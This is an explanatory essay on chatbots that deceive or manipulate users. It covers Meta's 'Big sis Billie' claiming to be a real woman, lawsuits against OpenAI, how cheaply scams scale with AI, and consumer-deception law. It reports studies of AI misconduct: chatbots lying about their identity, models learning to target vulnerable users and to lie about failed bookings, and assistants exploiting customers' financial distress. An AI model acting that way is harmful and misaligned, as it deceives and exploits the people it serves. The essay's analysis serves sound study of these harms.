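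The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), it repeatedly told him during romantic chats that it was a real woman. It invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He fell near a car park while hurrying through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

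The chatbot deceived Wongbandue about its identity, and the address it gave him added a false belief about the world. People who tell a pollster that chatbots are conscious may not really believe it, but Wongbandue acted on his belief by packing a suitcase.

Meta's chats began with a disclaimer that information might be inaccurate. This was little protection, since users could read it without learning that Billie was software. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta's internal guidelines let chatbots claim to be real. Reuters also found nothing in the more than 200 pages of guidelines to stop a chatbot from proposing a meeting in person. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed this.

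The death was an accident, and a fitter man would have caught the train, found no Billie at the address and gone home embarrassed. We also can't infer from one case how often such things happen. But the chatbot's invitation gave a frail man a reason to go out alone at night, and a company that gives enough frail people such a reason can expect some of them to fall.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued chatbot makers over deaths. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

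Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group of cases against OpenAI had grown to 33 by 1 December. It was still unsettled whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability rules, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations which convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

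Tech Justice Law filed two other suits the same week on behalf of people who survived what it calls AI-induced psychosis. It says ChatGPT exploited Mariah Hill's longing to communicate with a dead loved one and Garrett Works's wish for a reliable source of information.

In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A judge has let two other suits continue over the deaths of a man named Soelberg, who killed himself, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her family blames her death on delusions that ChatGPT encouraged in him.

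Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes two older cases. Garcia v. Character Technologies, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, settled before the court ruled on the merits. In Raine v. OpenAI, the court had not decided by early 2026 whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused the harm.

These cases involve quite different beliefs:

| Case | False belief, if the allegations are true | State of the case |
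|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Unclear; the chatbot played a fictional character, and the company says it tells users its characters aren't real | Settled |
| Raine | None needed; the complaint is that ChatGPT failed to disengage | Undecided |
| Habib | About the world: that a good life was impossible for him | Among the 33 |
| Hill | Unclear; close to identity deception if she thought the dead person was answering | Filed October 2026 |
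| Works | About the chatbot: that it was a reliable authority | Filed October 2026 |
| Soelberg and Adams | About the world: paranoid delusions | Both suits continuing |
| Epilepsy | About medicine: that the schedule was safe | Filed in California |

This evidence is weaker than the number of suits suggests. Lawyers write complaints to win, and a death that follows months of conversation may have had other causes. The cases are also among the most severe, so they can't show how common such harm is. Dividing 33 by 800 million wouldn't show that either, because most people who are harmed never sue.

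If even a few of the allegations are true, though, a chatbot can do grave harm without passing for human. Most of these people knew the app was a chatbot when they opened it. Their families could not have learned of the danger from a Turing test in which the chatbot fooled no one.

State governments have also accused OpenAI itself of deceiving people. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If the charge is true, OpenAI deceived every parent who relied on those claims, including those whose children came to no harm.

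### What safeguards cost everyone else

Most people who talk to chatbots come to no harm, and safeguards change the product for them too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that most people have far fewer friends than they would like and that digital companions will probably add to their social lives without replacing anyone. Two people told Reuters that he had complained to his managers that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. A lonely man who enjoys talking to a chatbot loses something if it becomes dull.

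The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known example of this kind of trade-off in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident at a television station has trapped a technician called Jones under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

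This is hard to accept as a general rule, because nobody follows it. We don't limit cars to walking pace, even though doing so would prevent most road deaths. One difference is that nobody knows before a journey who will die, and nearly everyone gains from being able to drive, so each of us can accept the risk for ourselves.

Whether chatbots are more like the cars or more like Jones depends on how unevenly the risk falls. If everyone had the same small chance of being hurt, it might be reasonable to accept it. If the danger falls mainly on people who are confused or already delusional, they carry the risk while others get the benefit, and the case is more like Jones. Research on phishing and fraud suggests something in between, since people differ in how easily they are fooled, but not enough to form two separate groups.

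Many safeguards take so little away from other users that we can adopt them without settling whether a harm to few people can be serious. One such rule would forbid chatbots to tell users they are real people or to invite them to a street address. Someone who enjoys romantic role play might lose a moment of the illusion, but other users would lose almost nothing. Banning romantic chats altogether would take much more away from adults who know they are talking to a chatbot.

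Watching conversations for signs of illness puts a moderate burden on other users. To catch more of the people who need help, a company has to accept more false alarms, in which healthy users get an unwanted suggestion to call a crisis line. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent across several kinds of sensitive conversation. It graded those replies against its own rules, so harm may not have fallen by as much, but the company could clearly improve its replies without withdrawing the product from everyone else.

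### Ordinary fraud and older media

A defender can also say that chatbots, even if a few men fall in love with them, are a minor problem compared with the deception people already put up with. Reuters obtained documents in which Meta projected that 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated internally that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

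But fraud is evidence that harm to a minority can be serious. If only one scam ad in a million defrauds someone, 15 billion ads a day still lead to 15,000 victims a day. Nearly everyone else scrolls past, and nobody concludes that the fraud is harmless. The comparison may give a regulator with a small staff a good reason to deal with scam ads first, but it doesn't show that the smaller harm isn't serious.

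Older media are a better comparison for the defender. Novels, films and radio plays have presumably always misled or upset a few people, and few of us would want to ban them for it. If a viewer falls in love with a soap opera character, we feel sorry for him but don't think the programme should be cancelled.

Unlike a chatbot, a soap opera character won't reply to a confused viewer's letter to say that she is real and tell him where she lives. A chatbot can correct a user's mistake or strengthen it, and its maker has some control over which it does. A soap opera's producers can't do much for one confused viewer without spoiling the programme for everybody, but Meta could have had its chatbot Billie tell one man the truth.

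### Whether the victims could have known better

Saying that someone could have known better implies that they were able to find out and had some reason to try. Wongbandue may not have been able to find out, because of his stroke. Robert Epstein, who wrote to "Ivana" for months, was better able to than almost anyone, but at first he had no reason to suspect a machine. The accusation fits best when someone understands a clear warning and carries on anyway.

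Even if the people a chatbot fools are careless, it isn't obvious that this weakens their claim to protection. If a woman leaves her front door unlocked, a man who walks in and takes her television is still a burglar. Her carelessness is a reason to give her advice, and perhaps a smaller insurance payout, but it doesn't excuse the burglar. Similarly, a user's credulity doesn't entitle a company to have its chatbot tell him that it is a woman in New York.

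A better argument on the other side is that protection costs money and causes inconvenience, and people who take care may resent putting up with both for the sake of those who don't. People may also never learn to look after themselves if somebody always steps in. That second point would be more persuasive if people reliably learnt from being fooled. But in the company that sent its staff eight fake emails, warning people beforehand helped, while training them after their mistakes didn't.

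Credulity does matter when the other party did nothing to mislead. Suppose a man reads a clearly labelled short story by a chatbot, takes it for a news report and sells his shares. He has a weak claim against the chatbot's company, because he ignored the label. Cases are harder when a general warning is followed by a specific falsehood. A notice at the top of a chat about possible errors gives a user little reason to disbelieve a warm personal assurance an hour later.

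Vulnerable people are also too large a group to be left to the care of their relatives. Robert Mahari of Stanford, in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), points out that the group could include anyone who is lonely. He worries that lawmakers will concentrate on age checks for children. An age check would not have stopped Wongbandue, who was an adult, from using the chatbot.

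### Paternalism

Some people would object to safeguards even if the safeguards didn't burden other users. They would argue that adults have a right to run their own lives, even badly, and that protecting them against their will is paternalism. For example, a widow may know that her companion is software and prefer it to the men she has met. On this view, officials shouldn't tell her that she is making a mistake.

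The objection has force in her case, but it is much weaker where there is deception. John Stuart Mill firmly opposed paternalism, yet in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, Mill thought, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Wongbandue wanted to visit a woman in New York. Telling him that no such woman existed would have saved him a journey that couldn't get him what he wanted.

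Mill thought that people who know about a danger should normally decide for themselves whether to risk it. By that standard, telling a widow that her companion is a chatbot isn't paternalistic, but forbidding her to use it is. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly. These exceptions would cover many of the people in the lawsuits, but someone has to decide to whom they apply.

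Chatbot makers are currently largely responsible for identifying the users at risk, but they have no reliable way to do so. A novelist working on a paranoid narrator may type much the same things as someone who is becoming delusional. Even specialists disagree about how a chatbot should respond. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether particular replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

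A chatbot's mistakes matter less if its response is mild. If it wrongly declines to confirm that aircraft are stealing the novelist's thoughts, he can explain that he is writing a book. If it locks his account or sends the police to his house, he has good reason to complain. So the paternalism objection counts heavily against drastic intervention on weak evidence, but very little against telling people the truth.

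### People who were never fooled

A chatbot that deceives one person can also hurt others. Suzanne Adams's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her son's delusions and that she died because of them. If that is true, her own scepticism and good sense could not have protected her from what he believed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought deception by machines could harm almost everybody, though less directly. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people" and argued that the law should ban both making them and passing them on. Even if we teach one another reliable ways to expose the fakes, he wrote, "the cost of such deepfakes to human trust will be enormous". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces his main arguments.

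Chatbots that fool few people could still harm the people they don't fool, as counterfeit money does. A shopkeeper who never accepts a forged note still has to check every note, and customers with genuine notes have to wait. Suppose that one in ten profiles on a dating site is a chatbot, and that a careful user asks for a ten-minute video call before trusting anyone. She may never be fooled, but nine in ten of her calls will be to check on honest people, and she will lose the chance to meet other honest people who refuse the call.

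A user who trusted nobody would avoid the calls but, like Turing's over-cautious jurors, would be wrong about every real person. *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes the journalist Tom Chatfield, who takes Dennett's worry further. He writes that if anyone can produce a convincing person at will, our whole practice of weighing one another's claims and experiences is at risk.

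One reader of Daily Nous objected that Dennett had undermined his own case. Dennett had long held that we may treat something as having beliefs whenever that helps us predict it, and this can work for chatbots as well as for people. Other readers answered that a machine with beliefs still isn't a person. Their reply is sound, because a ban on impersonation concerns deception about identity, and people can support it whatever they think about machine minds.

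The larger problem is that Dennett was making a forecast and did not measure how much trust would be lost. People have long received forged letters and junk email, and they still read their mail. Checking for fakes is a real burden, but it could turn out to be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how common fakes become and how easily people can expose them. Dennett wanted to make fakes easy to expose, with hidden marks like those that protect banknotes and heavy penalties for removing them.

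### An experiment in covert persuasion

Dennett also predicted that counterfeit people would talk us into policies and convictions that leave us open to more manipulation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

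Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert result is compatible with no effect (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), but a broader measure based on three questions did show a small effect, about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how much voters like a candidate.

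Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But among people who did hear the argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained discussion.

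People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the others to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this on its customers might lose some of them.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a whole country's politics through passing remarks. Most of the design favoured persuasion, since participants were paid to chat regularly and few Americans have firm views on basic income. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, whereas a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

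The experiment is weaker evidence against Dennett because everyone in it knew they were talking to a machine. An assistant that brings up basic income while helping with a holiday seems odd, but a friend can bring up politics at any time. A chatbot that passed for a friend might therefore draw people into the kind of long, open arguments that moved opinion by 21 points. The experiment also didn't measure whether people trust one another less when any stranger online might be a machine.

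A shift of one point would still mean that about one person in a hundred, on balance, had changed sides. Velez and colleagues expect an even smaller effect in a prominent election, where people's views are harder to change, but they point out that effects of this size could matter in a close vote. The result would then also affect people whose minds the chatbot never changed.

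## How deceivers find the people who are easiest to fool

If only one person in 10,000 will fall for a deception, someone who tries it on people at random will waste nearly all his effort. Whether he bothers depends on how much time or money each attempt takes and how well he can pick out likely victims in advance. The rarity of susceptible people therefore limits the damage only as long as they are hard to find.

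### Why a scammer might prefer an unconvincing story

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tried to explain why scammers keep using a story so notorious that many people laugh at it. The scammer emails strangers about a fortune stuck abroad, offers them a share for helping to get it out, and then asks for money to cover the costs. He has already invented the fortune and the corrupt officials, so he could just as easily say he was from Switzerland. Yet in one online collection of these emails, 51 per cent put the fortune in Nigeria and another 34 per cent elsewhere in West Africa.

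Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes the scammer hours. He loses money on people who write back and forth for a week and then work out what is going on. He can't see who is gullible, but an absurd story puts these people off at the start, so those who do reply are more gullible and much more likely to pay.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails make money. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian story because it is cheap and has worked before, while a few scammers with better stories earn more. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on which story scammers use.

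### The break-even point

Call someone a viable victim if they would really hand over money when approached. Approaching everyone in a population pays only if

share of viable victims × gain per victim > cost per target.

Herley writes this in the equivalent form d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of viable victims, C is the cost of approaching one person, and G is the gain from a victim minus that cost.

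Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would fall for a scam and pay $2,000. Each target is then worth 20 cents on average. A human who spends half an hour on each target, even at $2 an hour, costs $1 per target and loses 80 cents on average. A chatbot that does the same work for 2 cents makes 18 cents. With a million targets, either method would take $200,000 from the same 100 victims, but the human labour would cost $1 million and the chatbot $20,000, so only the chatbot makes it profitable to go after them.

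Real chatbots can cost about this little to run. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten language models play a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. All 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of them. This success rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay, because the buyers were language models and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The cost is more informative, although the conversations were short, and successful sellers typically got paid by the third turn.

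Cheap conversation also changes which story works best. Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable victims worth $2,000 each. An absurd story gets replies from 40 of the 100 and from one in 2,000 of everyone else. A plausible story gets replies from 80 of the 100 and from one in 20 of everyone else. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
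| Viable victims who reply | 40 | 80 |
| Other people who reply | about 500 | about 50,000 |
| Result at $20 per conversation | $69,000 profit | $842,000 loss |
| Result at 5 cents per conversation | $80,000 profit | $157,000 profit |

A scammer who relies on human labour makes money only if his story is absurd enough to scare most people away, and it also scares away 60 of the 100 viable victims. With a chatbot, he makes more from a plausible story, which loses only 20 of them. The extra 40 victims would have seen through the absurd story, so the victims of a chatbot scam may be less gullible than those of the old emails.

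### How rare victims used to be safe

Herley thought his model was largely good news. A scammer who ranks people by how promising they look should work down the list until the next person's chance of paying no longer justifies the cost. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is a viable victim, the scammer should go after 82 per cent of the viable victims. If only one in a hundred is, he should go after 34 per cent, because reaching the rest would waste time on too many people who won't pay. Making viable victims ten times rarer therefore cuts the number of them he attacks by a factor of 24.

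Variety protects people in the same way. Herley imagines 10,000 different scams, each of which works on a different 1 in 10,000 people. Everyone is then vulnerable to one of them, but under his assumptions the scammers would do best to attack fewer than 1 per cent of people.

This protection depends on failed attempts being expensive. If a victim is worth $2,000 and a conversation costs $20, the scammer loses money on average by pursuing anyone with less than a 1 per cent chance of paying. If a conversation costs 5 cents, that threshold falls to one in 40,000.

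Herley also described a Catch-22 in which a scammer needs to learn from many past victims to recognise rare ones, but can't find many until he can recognise them. A chatbot makes gathering this experience less work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) predicted that software able to carry on the first few exchanges might identify gullible respondents before a human took over.

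Deceivers can also approach people whom someone else has already defrauded. In "recovery" scams, fake lawyers or officials offer to get back money that the victim lost earlier. ASIS International reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. If one in ten people on a list of past victims would pay $2,000 (again an invented figure), each name would be worth $200, a thousand times as much as a name picked at random. People who have lost their savings have a strong reason to want to believe an offer to return the money, even if they aren't gullible by nature.

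### A week of texting with a machine

In romance-baiting scams, a stranger spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom had been low-level workers and victims of human trafficking. The insiders described systematic screening, in which workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely and trusting. These accounts are better evidence of selection than the wording of Nigerian emails, though these scammers select by talking to people rather than by telling an absurd story.

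In one operation with a staff of about 300, 87 per cent worked on making contact and winning trust. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could win trust in a seven-day experiment with 22 people, mostly from a university community. Each participant had to spend at least 15 minutes a day texting with a person and at least 15 with a language model, and believed that both were people. Both partners followed the same general plan for building a friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment.

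Forty-six per cent of participants complied with the model, compared with 18 per cent with the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the model more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. One called it "a very good listener".

The evidence for a gap in compliance is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the model and four who complied with the human. If those are the exact numbers, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the model. The model also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle app. The human partners had six hours of training, far less practice than a real scammer has, and nobody asked for money.

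The experiment is better evidence that a machine can pass for a friend for a week when nobody suspects it, as "Ivana" may have done with Robert Epstein. Several participants had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the model's excuses. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They had apparently seen enough to recognise the machine, but had no reason to look for one until they were told.

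At the time of the interviews, scammers had automated only part of their work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily in their work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. This is compatible with Squire's figure of 1.5 cents, because weeks of affectionate messages use far more text than a quick sale, and the prices date from different years.

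### How much AI-assisted fraud costs

The FBI's 2026 report on online crime in 2025 was its first to have a section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the bureau received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of nearly $893 million, which is about 4 per cent of all reported losses and about $40,000 per complaint on average. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. For comparison, IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded $929 million in losses from romance and similar confidence scams, with or without AI.

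The FBI says the AI figure may be too low. Victims who never learn that a machine wrote to them won't mention AI in their complaint. But the figure also covers faked voices and video, so it doesn't measure how many people lost money because they took a chatbot for a human.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, from the Consumer Federation of America. This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's by about the same factor. The higher number therefore seems to reflect an assumption about unreported crime, rather than separate evidence about AI.

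### Stopping the money instead of the deception

A scammer who has fooled someone still has to get the money. Squire points out that a real marketplace scam needs a listing, an account that the platform doesn't delete and a way to move the money. Banks and platforms can intervene at any of these points, however convincing the conversation was. They may have to intervene there, because the conversation itself can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly identified none of them.

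Some evidence suggests that late intervention works. HSToday reports that since 2024 the FBI's Operation Level Up has contacted more than 8,000 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment frauds and reduced their losses by more than $500 million. That is roughly $60,000 per person. The savings are an estimate, because nobody can observe how much these people would otherwise have lost, but they could be far smaller and still be worthwhile. Banks also have a financial reason to act. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) notes that they can be liable for reimbursing customers whom a scammer tricks into sending money.

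The break-even rule can be used to estimate how effective such controls must be. In the invented example, a target is worth 20 cents. If banks blocked nine out of ten payments, a target would be worth 2 cents. Any scammer who relied on human labour would then lose money, but one whose chatbot cost 1.5 cents per target would still make a small profit. If banks blocked 19 out of 20, a target would be worth 1 cent, and the chatbot would lose money too.

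Herley suggested another defence, supplying scammers with fake victims who waste their time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) deals with using AI agents for this. Wasted conversations hardly matter to a scammer whose chatbot does all the talking. But Gressel's insiders said that senior staff take over to extract the money, so a decoy that gets that far would waste the time of people who are more expensive to employ.

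### Selection without a fraudster

A chatbot can learn to single out susceptible people even when nobody has told it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the paper's main example, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

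Most of the simulated users approved of sound advice. But 2 per cent had background descriptions suggesting that they were easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

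A simple example shows why training has this effect. Suppose a chatbot earns one point for each satisfied user, and that out of every 100 users, 98 are satisfied by sound advice and 2 by encouragement of their bad habits. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 points, and one that encourages everyone's bad habits earns 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100 by giving each group the response it prefers.

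Standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language missed the change. The model that had trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. One reason is that the behaviour is rare overall. If a model behaves badly in 90 per cent of its conversations with 2 per cent of users, its overall rate is only 1.8 per cent. A bigger problem is that the test questions lack the signs of dependence that trigger the behaviour, so asking more of them would not help. To find the behaviour, testers need conversations like those in which the model learned it, and often only the company that trained the model has them.

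The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could make a developer overconfident. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a simulated booking service, where the model had learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through, this led it to talk customers out of booking instead.

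### What researchers have found since

The model Williams and colleagues used is long out of date, and their users were simulated, but more recent work shows that the incentive exists among real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more thumbs up than average to those with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained a model on such ratings without safeguards would reward the wrong behaviour, though this doesn't show that any company's model has learned to target people.

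In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked directly for targeting in customer-service assistants that had a secret business goal. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a business goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason, although nobody had told it to use that against the customer. No bank would block this transaction either, since the customer is accepting a genuine offer, even though it is worth $270 less than the refund.

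To measure this behaviour, Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They checked whether the business goal made a model exploit the first customer's situation more than the second's. This method avoids the weakness of average scores because every test includes the cue and a comparison without it.

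Fourteen of the models pushed the business goal, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine open-source models, the goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who mentioned money worries than for those who said they had none, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. Surprisingly, customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did.

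The study measured what the assistants wrote, which real customers might have ignored. Jiang and colleagues cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found in experiments with 10,101 people that how often a model tries to manipulate people poorly predicts how well it succeeds. They also cite an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option at least fivefold, though people still rated the advisers as helpful.

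Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant tendency to exploit distress or money worries. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the business goal. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in nearly a third of its replies, but having the goal increased its exploitation of customers' finances less when money was tight than when customers said money was not an issue. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

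## How the law decides how many deceived people are too many

A company whose chatbot misleads a few customers can argue that no sensible person would have believed it. Advertisers have used this defence for nearly a century, so judges and regulators have had to decide whose mistakes count.

### From the credulous to the reasonable consumer

Early American cases protected people who believed too easily. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), salesmen had told people that an encyclopaedia was free and that they were paying only for the updates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that citizens have no duty to suspect the people they do business with, because laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

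In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the Second Circuit upheld an order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, that a company stop calling its face cream "Rejuvenescence Cream". The company argued that no straight-thinking person could believe the cream restored youth. The judges replied that the law protected the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC didn't need to produce a deceived customer, because a capacity to deceive was enough.

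Taken literally, this rule has no lower limit, since almost any statement will mislead somebody. The FTC set a limit in the case of Heinz Kirchner, who advertised an inflatable swimming aid called Swim-Ezy as invisible under a bathing suit. A few readers might have thought he meant literally invisible, but the FTC (1963) considered this too far-fetched to matter. It compared them to people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC held that an advertisement isn't deceptive merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. But it would judge advertising aimed at an especially susceptible group, such as children, by its effect on that group.

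Kirchner lost on his claim that Swim-Ezy made people unsinkable. The device held up the hips, so it could push a non-swimmer's face under water. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order against him in *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964). The judges wrote that even if the device kept most users afloat, he could not advertise it to everyone as making them unsinkable, because the consequences for the others "might be tragic". So an advertisement can be unlawful even if it deceives only a small minority, when the danger to them is serious.

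The FTC (1983) changed its standard for deception from the credulous consumer to the reasonable one, in a policy statement that is still the usual starting point for American cases. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC adds in a footnote that misleading a "significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough.

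Under the statement, if a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the company intended it. A company that instructs its chatbot to say it is a real woman therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing that the men who believed it were foolish. A disclaimer doesn't necessarily help either, because reasonable people often don't read the small print.

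### Ten per cent, fifteen per cent

The FTC's statement gives no figure for a significant minority, and courts haven't fixed one either, but some cases give a rough idea. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. FTC* (1973), about advertisements for a "safe tire", the judges said they would find it hard to overturn the FTC's decision if the advertisement had misled 15 per cent, or even 10 per cent, of buyers. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson–Merck* (2002), a dispute between two makers of heartburn medicine, a court accepted a survey in which 15 per cent of people had been misled. But in *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), a survey found that 7.6 per cent of people confused two brands of salad dressing, and the judges counted that low figure against the complaining company. That was a trademark case, so it is only a loose guide to false advertising.

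One reason to hesitate below 10 per cent is that surveys are noisy. Some people will agree with almost anything an interviewer suggests, or tick a box at random. Researchers therefore often show a second group a harmless version of the advertisement and subtract that group's error rate. If 12 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second give the wrong answer, the advertisement accounts for only 5 percentage points. A small percentage may therefore be weak evidence that an advertisement misled anyone, but that doesn't mean its victims don't matter.

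The percentages also don't directly measure whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, because a survey counts everyone who was misled, reasonable or not. In practice, a high percentage is evidence that the mistake was reasonable, since it would be odd to call a sixth of the public unreasonable. A low percentage is harder to interpret, because the few people misled may be the most careful. For example, a false sentence on the last page of a contract might mislead only the one customer in a hundred who reads that far.

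### The average European and the vulnerable group

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) uses as its benchmark an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under its preamble, national courts must use their own judgement about how such a person would typically react, rather than apply a statistical test. A survey in which 15 per cent were misled therefore doesn't settle a European case. In *Compass Banca* (2024), however, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that biases in thinking can impair even the average consumer's decisions.

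The directive makes an exception for people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of such people, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. The trader need not have targeted them. This seems fairer than a rule based only on targeting, because a confused person is harmed just as much when the trader didn't intend it.

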